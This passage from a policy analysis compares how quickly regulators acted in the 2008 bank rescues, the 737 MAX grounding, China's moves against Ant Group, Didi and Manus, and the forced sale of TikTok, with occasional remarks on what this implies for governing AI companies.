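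A loan also takes effect almost as soon as the money arrives. A prohibition has to describe the forbidden conduct, and companies then look for ways around the description. Scott Alvarez, the Federal Reserve's chief lawyer, told the commission that officials had feared a broad rule would stop fair loans and a detailed one would be easy to evade. The detailed rule of December 2001 did prove easy to evade. But a rescue is fast only when officials can spend money without first asking for approval. Congress took 13 days to pass the rescue law, while the Federal Reserve took one day to rescue AIG.

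Officials demanded far less proof before rescuing a firm than before restricting subprime lending. The law required the Federal Reserve to be satisfied with the security for a loan, and nobody had to show that Bear Stearns had done anything wrong. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, justified the rescue to Congress by predicting severe damage if the firm defaulted. Critics of subprime lending, by contrast, had to prove that the damage was already widespread. The consumer lawyer Margot Saunders recalled asking at one Federal Reserve meeting, "How many anecdotes makes it real?" Patricia McCoy, a law professor who advised the Federal Reserve on consumer matters, told the commission that the central bank dismissed anyone who could not show a broad problem with "systemic consequences".

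Finally, officials could expect blame for restricting lending during the boom and for letting large firms fail during the crisis. A strict rule during the boom would have angered lenders and kept some people from buying homes, and nobody would have seen the crisis it prevented. Even Gramlich, who favoured tighter supervision, said that the Federal Reserve wanted to encourage growth in subprime lending. An official who let a large firm fail could expect to see the results within days.

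These causes overlapped in 2008, so we cannot tell from the evidence how much each contributed. But China restrained Ant Group and Didi quickly and against their will, which suggests that restraint is not inherently slow. American rescues have also remained quick, most recently in 2023, when officials protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors over a weekend.

### Lehman Brothers and the limits of the explanation

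Officials failed to rescue Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest securities firm, in what should have been an easy case. Its managers wanted help, and the Federal Reserve had used its emergency lending power for a similar firm six months earlier. Officials also had a deadline, because Moody's had warned on 9 September that it would cut Lehman's credit rating by three notches unless the firm found a buyer by 15 September. They spent the weekend trying to arrange a sale, and when that failed, they let Lehman file for bankruptcy early on Monday.

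Federal Reserve officials later said that they had no legal power to save Lehman because it did not have enough collateral for the loan it needed. The economist Laurence Ball disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), drawing on emails, documents and interviews that the commission and the bankruptcy court's examiner collected. He concludes that Lehman's collateral was adequate and that the Federal Reserve had the authority to lend. He also concludes that officials' doubts about their authority were not why they refused.

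The timing of the officials' argument bears on the second claim. *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support* (Ball, 2018) reports that the officials discussed lending to Lehman at length before the bankruptcy but hardly mentioned collateral or legal authority, and raised both afterwards.

Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* questions whether Lehman was solvent, whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully lend to an insolvent firm, and whether a loan would have contained the crisis. If Lehman was insolvent, Ball's claim about the Fed's legal authority is much weaker. His claim about motive could still be true, because officials may have had a good legal reason not to lend but acted for other reasons.

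The Federal Reserve's actions that weekend also make the legal explanation harder to accept. On the evening of 14 September, it widened the range of collateral it would take from other large securities firms, and by 17 September those firms had borrowed $59.7 billion. This shows how much discretion officials had over what counted as good collateral, though it does not prove that Lehman had enough to pledge.

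Politics may also explain why the government let Lehman fail. Ball, quoted in niepelt.ch's *Could the Fed have Rescued Lehman Brothers?*, names Treasury Secretary Paulson as the main decision-maker, even though Paulson had no legal authority over the Federal Reserve's loans. Ball thinks that strong political opposition to rescues influenced Paulson, and that neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve fully foresaw the damage. If so, officials expected more blame for rescuing Lehman than for letting it fail.

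Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September then changed the balance. The Dow fell by 4.4% that day, its worst day since the attacks of September 2001, and lending between banks came under severe strain. The next day, the same officials used the same emergency power to save AIG. The two cases differed in more than blame, because AIG owned valuable insurance businesses that it could pledge as collateral, and officials had just seen what a large failure could do. But the law had not changed between the two decisions, so legal authority alone cannot explain why officials rescued AIG and not Lehman.

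### Takeovers that shareholders challenged in court

The AIG rescue also gave the government control of the company, because the New York Fed demanded 79.9% of AIG's shares in return for its loan. A large shareholder, Starr International, sued. In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims ruled in *Starr International Co. v. United States* that the Federal Reserve Act did not allow the central bank to acquire the stake, but it awarded no money. In 2017 an appeals court set aside the ruling that the acquisition was unlawful, because any such claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, according to Justia's summary of *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017). AIG had declined to sue. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2018, so nine and a half years after the loan, no court had finally settled whether the government could take the shares.

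Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac challenged a later step, a 2012 agreement that made the companies hand over their profits to the Treasury. The Supreme Court decided the case, *Collins v. Yellen*, in June 2021. The 2008 law largely prevents courts from interfering with the regulator when it acts as conservator. The Court held that the regulator had stayed within its powers, so the law barred the shareholders' claim under it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Collins v. Yellen*. By seven votes to two, the justices also found that the law unconstitutionally limited the president's power to dismiss the regulator's director. They did not order the government to return the money, and sent the case back to a lower court, according to SCOTUSblog's *Despite constitutional violation, court rejects broad relief for shareholders of mortgage giants* (2021).

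Neither lawsuit delayed the takeovers, which were complete long before a judge ruled. In AIG's case, the government acted on doubtful authority and defended itself in court later. It could do so partly because the companies' boards had agreed to the takeovers. A board that opposed a takeover and had the money to keep operating could have asked a judge for a temporary restraining order on the first day.

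## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the company

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, can ground a dangerous model without going to a court or Congress. On 29 October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. The FAA let the model keep flying until 13 March 2019, three days after another one crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. In the months between the crashes, the FAA knew which system had malfunctioned and had estimated how many more crashes it might cause. But the agency depended on Boeing for much of its other information, which explains a good part of the delay.

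### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

Before an airline can fly a new model, the FAA must certify that the design meets safety standards. The manufacturer runs the tests and produces the evidence, and the FAA judges whether the evidence is good enough. The law lets the FAA delegate part of that judgment to private individuals or to a company, so some Boeing employees check Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf.

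Elwell (2019), the FAA's acting head, told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* that 79 organisations held such authorisations. Elwell argued that "this is not self-certification" because the FAA chooses what to delegate and oversees the work. The company, however, is responsible for protecting the employees who do it from undue pressure.

Delegation has advantages. The people who design an aircraft understand it better than outsiders do, and the FAA would need far more engineers to do all the checks itself. American regulators have delegated in some form since the 1920s, and by Elwell's figures only one airline passenger had died in an accident in the United States over ten years and more than 90 million flights. In 2018, Congress told the FAA to delegate more.

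In February 2012, the FAA decided that the MAX could qualify as a change to the original 737, which it had certified in 1967, and that Boeing's authorised staff could manage the project. It approved the aircraft in March 2017.

### How one faulty sensor could push the nose down

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor measured too large an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down for up to 10 seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it. To prevent it from restarting, they had to cut the power to the tail surface with two other switches.

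The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS would repeatedly push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times in six minutes on the Ethiopian one, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

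The Lion Air aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the day before. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

### The lag from each crash

| Date | Event | Days after first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people | 0 |
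| 6 November 2018 | Boeing warns airlines about faulty sensor readings | 8 |
| 7 November 2018 | FAA issues an emergency directive that adds instructions to flight manuals | 9 |
| 3 December 2018 | FAA staff prepare a crash-risk analysis | 35 |
| 21 January 2019 | Boeing submits a plan for new MCAS software | 84 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people | 132 |
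| By 12 March 2019 | China, Britain, France, Germany and others ground the MAX | 134 |
| 13 March 2019 | FAA grounds the MAX | 135 |

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX 135 days after the first crash and three days after the second. The three-day figure understates the delay, because a faster response to the first crash could have prevented the second.

Boeing's bulletin of 6 November counts as the first warning because it described the fault and the FAA had it. Some Boeing employees had raised similar concerns in 2016, but only inside the company. The FAA recognised the problem and issued an order within a day of the bulletin. That order failed, so the execution lag lasted another 126 days, until the grounding. Unlike at Enron or in the subprime mortgage market, nearly all the delay came after the first order.

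Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, wrote to the committee that by the time of the November directive, the agency had already decided that Boeing must change the design. Even if officials thought that pilots could handle the fault, they knew before March that the problem was serious and chose a temporary remedy that was too weak.

### The FAA's crash-risk analysis

The FAA has a standard method for estimating how many accidents a known fault will cause over the life of a fleet. For MCAS, its staff assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a malfunction. Even with the November directive in force, they projected that an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over 30 years if Boeing never fixed the software.

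The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure translated this into one crash every two years and accused the FAA of gambling with public safety. The FAA, however, expected a fix by July 2019, and fewer than 400 of those 4,800 aircraft were flying. If every aircraft flew for the full 30 years, the projection works out at

15 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1 crash per 9,600 aircraft-years.

The 387 aircraft in service by March would fly about 226 aircraft-years in seven months, so the chance of another crash before the fix would be about 2%. That risk is alarmingly high for an airliner, but it helps explain why officials thought they could wait.

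The estimate depended on the assumption that one crew in 100 would fail to handle the malfunction. At that rate, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 malfunctions over the life of the fleet. If one crew in ten failed instead, the same malfunctions would cause 150 crashes, and the chance of another crash before July would be about one in five. Of the two Lion Air crews that had already faced the fault, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot's help.

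Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 flight simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, whereas FAA guidance allows four seconds for this kind of fault. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. This is the clearest way that depending on Boeing delayed the grounding, because the FAA calculated the risk of waiting without a result that might have changed the answer.

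The analysis also did not reach some of the people who needed it. FAA staff presented it to a review board in Seattle on 11 December, but Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, later told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019, Bahrami and colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". The FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known about the analysis. The agency was no more forthcoming with an independent panel that Congress set up to review the risk method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

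### What the FAA did not know

In 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the tail but did not repeat several tests it had run on the earlier version. Courthouse News, citing the inspector general's 2020 timeline, reported that the FAA's certification engineers did not learn of the change, although government staff who took part in flight tests did. The FAA was therefore partly at fault, because one of its offices had information that another needed. Boeing also asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

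Delegation could fail even when an employee did the job properly. In June 2016, for example, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA emailed colleagues to ask what would happen if the sensor was faulty. An engineer wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. An FAA engineer might have received the same answer, but would probably have found it easier to demand proof.

The FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail until January 2019, almost two years after it had certified the aircraft. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the arrangements at Boeing did not give the employees who acted for the FAA enough independence.

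The FAA continued to depend on Boeing after the Lion Air crash. Its emergency directive relied on Boeing's analysis and listed almost the same symptoms as Boeing's bulletin. In the directive, the FAA told pilots to use an existing procedure for a runaway tail surface and did not mention MCAS. It had deleted the name from a draft, and later explained that an unfamiliar term might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". Endsley thought that an MCAS malfunction looked quite different to pilots from the fault the procedure was written for, and that the FAA should have required training.

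### Waiting for data

On 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, the FAA told other countries that it had no data to draw conclusions from. On the evening of 12 March, Elwell said that the FAA's review gave no basis for grounding the aircraft and that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify doing so. By then, many foreign authorities had already grounded it.

These authorities do not seem to have had better evidence than the FAA. Two new aircraft of the same model had crashed within minutes of take-off, less than five months apart, and they considered that enough to ground the MAX until someone could show it was safe, whereas the FAA wanted evidence that it was unsafe. The FAA had also certified the aircraft, so grounding it meant casting doubt on its own work. But the other authorities had also let the MAX fly after the Lion Air crash, and acted only after the second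 one.

The FAA had searched the records of American airlines and found no problems, but this was weak evidence. The FAA itself estimated that the fault would occur about once in 96 aircraft-years, and American airlines had only 74 of these aircraft, so even a dangerous design would have produced less than one malfunction a year on average. A second crash gave officials much more information. If it had the same cause as the first, the December estimate was probably far too low.

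In 2023, the inspector general found that FAA engineers in the Seattle certification office had recommended grounding the plane sooner than the agency did, because the crashes looked similar (Wallace, *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*). Senior officials waited for more detailed data, and some of the information they had suggested that the crashes were unrelated. One engineer's draft analysis put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but the engineer never finished it and managers did not review it, because detailed flight data had not arrived.

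Boeing provided the missing evidence. On the morning of 13 March, its staff called Bahrami and showed the FAA the two flight paths laid over each other. An investigator had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were retracted, which is when MCAS can activate. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and said they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m. When Elwell testified two months later, he attributed the new evidence to the Ethiopian investigation and satellite tracking, and did not mention Boeing's call.

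The FAA acted within hours once it was convinced, but the timing depended partly on when Boeing shared what it knew. Boeing shared the evidence from Ethiopia within three days, but it apparently never volunteered the simulator result from 2012. Governments that learn of AI incidents from developers' own reports are in a similar position.

### The case for the FAA and Boeing

Boeing and the FAA both argued that they had followed the rules. In December 2018, Boeing gave the FAA a presentation that listed several failures it had not fully tested, and concluded that none of this broke any regulation. A draft FAA review reached the same conclusion in February 2019. According to the Department of Transportation, an official committee appointed after the crashes agreed that both had followed the certification process, and considered the process effective overall but in need of reform. The senior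 Republicans on the House committee said much the same in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, adding that the FAA and Boeing must re-evaluate their assumptions. Boeing said it had made "robust improvements" to the flight controls and was committed to transparency with the FAA (Insurance Journal, 2020).

The committee's Democratic staff replied that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. This may excuse some of the individuals, but it makes the case more worrying, because following the rules more closely would not have produced a faster response. The inspector general found that the FAA's wait in March 2019 followed its usual process, and called that process outdated.

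Dickson told Congress that the FAA had believed the November directive would keep the aircraft safe while Boeing changed the software, according to Aerospace America. He also said the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash, but later acknowledged in writing that it had known after the crash about the faulty sensor and how MCAS responded. Grounding a safe aircraft would have been an expensive mistake, and a regulator that grounds a fleet after every crash would make that mistake often, so a temporary directive was defensible in November. It became much harder to defend after the December analysis, especially as the FAA let Boeing deliver nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

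Boeing told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that it might finish the fix in about six weeks. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after 616 days on the ground. The FAA checked the redesign's compliance itself instead of delegating the work to Boeing, according to HSToday.

### The grounding of January 2024 and its aftermath

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The FAA grounded that version of the aircraft "within hours", by its own account, before it knew why the panel had failed.

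The FAA already had the power to ground aircraft in 2018, so new legal authority does not explain why it acted faster this time. The evidence was much simpler. Anyone could see the hole, pilots could not have caused it, and inspectors could check the same panel on other aircraft. The FAA could also ground fewer aircraft and describe what would get them flying again. Officials had probably learned from 2019 as well, when critics blamed them for waiting. One case is not enough to separate these explanations, but the FAA could act fast without Boeing's analysis when the fault was visible.

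The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and fixing production problems at Boeing were not effective. The FAA's policy required at least 18 audits a year across Boeing and its suppliers. The agency exceeded that minimum from 2021 to 2023, but the inspector general still called the policy "inadequate for a manufacturer as large and complex as Boeing", according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024).

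After the door-plug failure, the FAA refused to let Boeing build more than 38 MAX aircraft a month until it had resolved its quality problems. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, a task that FAA inspectors had taken over for the MAX in 2019. Boeing's staff and the inspectors were to alternate weeks. In October, the FAA raised the production limit to 42 a month. By June 2026, two of the 14 recommendations in the DOT Office of Inspector General's certification audit remained open. One was to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models, as Boeing had done with MCAS on the 737.

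## Ant Group and Didi: how China stopped two companies within days

In 2020, Chinese regulators halted Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the world's largest, ten days after the speech that provoked them. Eight months later, they removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores four days after the company listed in New York. By comparison, the FAA took 135 days to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash. But both Chinese companies had grown for years under light rules, so how fast the regulators acted depends heavily on which event you count from.

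### Ant Group's cancelled share offering

Jack Ma founded both the online retailer Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group, a financial technology company. Ant runs the payment app Alipay, and by 2020 it also arranged small loans for hundreds of millions of people and businesses. Banks supplied almost 98% of the money, so Ant bore little of the loss if borrowers defaulted. American mortgage lenders that sold on their loans before 2008 were in a similar position.

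Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. Fortune (2020) put the offering at $35 billion, and Euromoney's *Shanghai Stock Exchange delays Ant's IPO* at $37 billion. On 24 October, Ma told a financial summit in Shanghai that state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality. He also called the Basel Accords, international agreements on bank regulation, a "club for the elderly".

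According to *Agility Over Stability*, by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2022), a committee led by Vice Premier Liu He decided on 31 October that similar financial businesses should face the same regulation. On 2 November, four regulators summoned Ma and other Ant executives. The regulators also published draft rules that would require online lenders to supply at least 30% of any loan they funded jointly with a bank. Ant had been supplying about 2%.

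The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day, and Ant suspended its Hong Kong listing less than an hour later, according to CGTN's *Ant Group's IPO in Shanghai and Hong Kong halted* (2020). In its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), the exchange treated the summons and a change in the "regulatory environment" as material matters under Article 26 of the rules for registering shares on its technology board and Article 60 of its own review rules. It said that, as a result, Ant "may no longer meet" the listing conditions or disclosure requirements.

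This concern was reasonable, because investors had ordered shares in a technology company that might soon have to hold capital like a bank. But officials had created the problem themselves by summoning Ma and publishing the draft rules on Monday. On Tuesday, the exchange cited the summons and the new regulatory environment as reasons to stop the listing.

### Didi's removal from app stores

Didi began trading in New York on 30 June 2021 after raising $4.4 billion, according to Caixin Global (2021). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data, had reportedly urged the company to postpone the listing and check its data security first. Didi said it had not known that an investigation was coming, as Munroe, Sun and Murdoch (2021) reported for Reuters. Both accounts could be true, because the CAC could have advised Didi to wait without telling it about an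 investigation.

On the evening of 2 July, an office of the CAC announced a national security review of Didi and stopped it from registering new users during the review. Two days later, the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app for illegally collecting and using personal information. On 9 July, it ordered the removal of 25 more Didi apps, according to *Didi warns of 'adverse impact' after 25 apps are removed* (Chan, 2021).

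| Company | Date | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24 October 2020 | Ma criticises financial regulation | 0 |
| Ant | 2 November 2020 | Four regulators summon Ma | 9 |
| Ant | 3 November 2020 | Shanghai exchange suspends the listing | 10 |
| Ant | 7 July 2023 | Regulators announce the final fine | 986 |
| Didi | 30 June 2021 | Shares begin trading in New York | 0 |
| Didi | 2 July 2021 | CAC opens a review and halts new registrations | 2 |
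| Didi | 4 July 2021 | CAC orders the app's removal from stores | 4 |
| Didi | 21 July 2022 | CAC announces the fine | 386 |

Officials stopped Didi from gaining customers and Ant from selling shares, but both companies stayed in business. Anyone who had already installed Didi's app could keep using it (DiDi, 2021).

### Why officials could act so quickly

Chinese agencies answer to the same party leadership, which also controls officials' careers, so an agency has little reason to resist once the leaders have decided. Malay Mail (2020) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed officials, that President Xi Jinping personally decided to halt Ant's offering. China had also set up Liu He's committee in 2017 to coordinate its financial regulators. The Volcker rule, by contrast, had to wait until five American agencies agreed.

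The law was also broad enough to cover almost anything. The CAC reviewed Didi under measures that mainly concern the network products and services that operators of critical infrastructure buy, as DigiChina's *CAC Announces 'Cybersecurity Review' of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021) explains. A share listing abroad does not obviously fall under these measures, but their list of risks ends with "other factors" that could harm national security. Before Didi, the CAC's review office had not publicly announced a review of any company since the measures took effect in June 2020, according to Inside Privacy. The CAC did not set out detailed rules requiring companies with a lot of data to pass a review before listing abroad until after it had acted against Didi.

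Chinese companies can challenge an agency in court, but few do, and Zhang notes that Alibaba thanked its regulator after a fine of almost $2.8 billion in 2021. American companies sue much more readily, as TikTok did. Because a court challenge was unlikely, the CAC could restrain Didi first and complete its case later. Two of the three data laws under which it fined Didi took effect in September and November 2021, after it had removed the app. The CAC answered that the violations had continued. It also found that Didi's data handling seriously affected national security, according to its statement, translated by Webster (2022) in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses*. The agency kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the haste.

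Officials also did not need either company's help to carry out the orders. A stock exchange can refuse to list a company's shares, and a few app stores can stop downloads across the country. Ant's planned listing also gave officials a deadline, since cancelling the offering would have been much harder once the public owned the shares. They acted against Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York, and people who had just bought them took heavy losses. These measures work best against a company that needs new investors or customers. Removing an app from stores would do little to stop a company from running AI models on its own computers.

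### Long leniency followed by sudden severity

Zhang argues that Chinese regulation swings from leniency to severity because the leaders have the power to act but lack information. When the leaders want growth, regulators avoid enforcement that might threaten it and hesitate to report problems. In its annual work reports from 2018 to 2020, the government called for a tolerant and cautious approach to online platforms. Companies lobby to keep the rules light, and censorship limits complaints from the public. The leaders may therefore learn of a problem only when it threatens social or financial stability. They then order a campaign, and agencies that had held back compete to show their loyalty by being strict.

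Ant's history fits the lenient half of this account well. Alipay operated in a legal grey area until the central bank issued rules for payment companies in 2010. In 2013, Alibaba introduced Yu'e Bao, a fund that paid Alipay customers more interest than banks did, and the central bank set no limits on it until 2017. The securities regulator also fast-tracked Ant's share offering. But by 2018, the central bank was drafting stricter capital rules for financial technology companies. If that counts as recognition, the decision lag was about two years, and the ten days were only the last part of it.

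The harsh treatment of Ant was also less sudden than it seemed. The central bank issued several rules on digital finance in the summer of 2020. After Ant applied to list, the bank published draft guidelines for regulating Ant and similar companies as financial holding companies. Ma's speech therefore explains the timing better than the policy. Zhang also traces the crackdown to a dispute between Ant and its regulators, and points to three days of articles in a central bank newspaper that rebutted Ma. Those articles appeared after the speech, so they would fit simple retaliation just as well. The draft rules are much better evidence of an existing dispute because they came before the speech.

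Didi fits the pattern, but Zhang's explanation for the pattern applies less clearly. The CAC dated the company's violations to June 2015, six years before it acted, but did not say when it had learned of them, so the recognition lag is unknown. Regulators apparently knew enough to advise Didi against listing. Didi's decision to ignore that advice seems to have prompted them to act, and that has little to do with a shortage of information at the top. Zhang also built the theory partly from the Ant and Didi cases, so they are not an independent test of it.

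The final penalties took far longer than the first orders. A cybersecurity review should normally end within 45 days, but the CAC fined Didi 384 days after opening one. It fined the company 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. The company's fine was more than 4% of its annual revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022).

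Regulators fined Ant 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million) 976 days after the suspension. The fine was less than the 9.6 billion yuan Ant had earned in a single quarter (Fortune, 2023). By then, the securities regulator considered most of the problems with online platforms' financial businesses fixed and was moving to "normalised supervision" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023).

Restraining a company before completing the case against it makes sense when the harm would be irreversible. But a mistaken order can then last for a year or more before anyone has to justify it in full.

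### What the crackdown cost

Chinese technology companies lost more than $800 billion of market value within six months of their peak in February 2021, according to a press count that Zhang cites. The interviewer in Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More* put the cost of the whole crackdown at more than $1 trillion. Both figures are totals of lost market value and don't isolate the losses the crackdown caused. The $800 billion figure starts from a peak, which makes the fall look larger, and it leaves out the initial reaction to Ant's suspension three months before that peak. An event study would be more informative because it would compare each company's share price in the days around an announcement with the prices of similar companies that the announcement did not affect.

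An episode in May 2021 does show how nervous investors had become. The chief executive of Meituan, a food delivery company under antitrust investigation, posted an ancient poem about an emperor who suppressed dissent. Investors read it as a complaint about the government, and Meituan lost $26 billion of market value in two days.

The effect on investment is harder to establish. Zhang argued that the crackdown had made investors demand higher returns for holding Chinese technology shares and had discouraged foreign investment in the sector. Yet by mid-2021, global investors had increased their holdings of Chinese stocks and bonds by almost 40% in a year, to more than $800 billion. That total covers far more than technology companies, so it does not refute Zhang's argument, but it suggests that foreign investors had not pulled out of China as a whole.

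However, stricter lending rules may have prevented serious losses at Chinese banks. In 2022, Zhang thought that the campaign had strengthened the regulators and improved data security in the short term, but warned that agencies without strong court oversight tend to go too far. In the later Project Syndicate interview, Zhang saw few if any positive outcomes, saying that the crackdown had failed to bring in new competitors and seemed to have entrenched the existing giants.

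### Manus and Meta in 2026

China has since intervened in the sale of an AI company. Meta bought Manus, which makes an AI agent, for more than $2 billion on 29 December 2025. Manus had started in China, but its parent company had closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities began investigating shortly after the companies announced the deal, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

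The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The order came by early May 2026, judging by the dates in *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By 12 June, Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). On 11 August, 225 days after the purchase, Manus announced that it would become independent again.

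This took much longer than stopping Ant's offering, partly because Meta already owned Manus. The two companies had to separate their systems, and Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the purchase. Still, China reversed a completed deal between an American buyer and a company based in Singapore.

The case is much weaker evidence of how China would respond to a dangerous AI system, because officials objected to who owned Manus, not to anything its software had done. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview published by The Strategist, Zhang described a rather lax approach to AI, meant to give Chinese companies an advantage over foreign rivals. Ant and Didi had enjoyed similar leniency before 2020.

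## TikTok: a forced sale that took more than five years

The Chinese company ByteDance launched TikTok, an app for sharing short videos, in 2017. On 6 August 2020, President Donald Trump ordered a ban on business with ByteDance because China might misuse the app. American officials tried to remove TikTok from app stores that year, but a judge blocked the removal hours before it was due to start. China later removed Didi from app stores four days after the company's stock market listing. ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's American operations on 22 January 2026, 1,995 days after Trump's order, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026).

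Officials had noticed the problem before Trump's order. The armed forces had already banned TikTok from government phones, and a 2024 House report recounted five years of official concern, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The order counts as the decision, so all 1,995 days were execution lag. Execution was also the longest lag for the 737 MAX.

### Why officials saw a threat

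TikTok collects its users' locations and browsing and search histories. In *Executive Order 13942*, Trump (2020) warned that the Chinese Communist Party could use this data to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies. He also feared that the party could censor videos about subjects such as the Hong Kong protests, or spread disinformation through the app.

Chinese law requires ByteDance to help with intelligence work and to give the government access to private data. In China, ByteDance also develops the algorithm that chooses which videos TikTok users see. In September 2020, the US Commerce Department concluded that TikTok posed an "immitigable risk" unless ByteDance sold it completely.

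The public evidence showed that China could use TikTok's data, but not that it had. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found ample evidence that China was a threat but "less substantial" evidence about TikTok itself. TikTok later argued that China had better ways to gather intelligence. In 2025, the Supreme Court accepted that China might not yet have used TikTok's data, but deferred to Congress's prediction that it could. The government also filed classified evidence, which the justices did not consider, so officials may have known more than they could say publicly.

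### The orders and injunctions of 2020

Trump based the ban on emergency economic powers and gave the Commerce Department 45 days to list the forbidden transactions. Eight days later, after a foreign investment review, *Order—Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd* (Trump, 2020) gave ByteDance 90 days to sell TikTok's American operations.

The Commerce Department introduced the ban in stages to leave time to negotiate a sale. App stores had to drop TikTok by the end of 27 September, while the companies that hosted its data could continue until 12 November. The department had already postponed the first deadline by a week, a delay that *TikTok Wins Round One* (Chesney, 2020) attributes to a proposed deal with Oracle and Walmart.

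TikTok sued on 18 September, the day the department published its list. Nichols heard the case on 27 September and blocked the app-store ban that day because of two exemptions in the emergency-powers law. The law had never covered personal communications, and in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, Congress also exempted "informational materials". Congress extended that exemption to new media such as compact discs in 1994, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's second opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020).

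The law forbids even indirect regulation of such materials. The government argued that it was only banning transactions between businesses, but Nichols replied that the ban aimed to stop Americans from exchanging videos, photographs and news. The government also warned that this reading would leave the president unable to stop a hostile state from dominating the country's data services. Nichols wrote that "there is something to this argument" but found no support for it in the law's text.

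On 30 October, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2020) blocked the whole ban on similar grounds, in a case brought by TikTok users. Nichols did the same on 7 December.

Neither injunction covered the separate order to sell TikTok, so the gap in the statute does not explain why that order failed. Officials extended its deadline twice, eventually to 4 December, and then let the extension lapse, according to Law Commentary's *Federal Judge Blocks TikTok Ban*. The order let the attorney general take any steps necessary to enforce it, and it remained on the books until Trump amended it in September 2025.

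### Two years of talks and a new law

Joe Biden became president in January 2021. On 19 February, an appeals court paused ByteDance's lawsuit against the sale order so that the new administration could review the matter and negotiate a remedy short of a sale. In June, Biden replaced the TikTok ban with general criteria for judging foreign apps, according to Digital Policy Alert. Two courts had already blocked the ban, so revoking it probably caused little delay.

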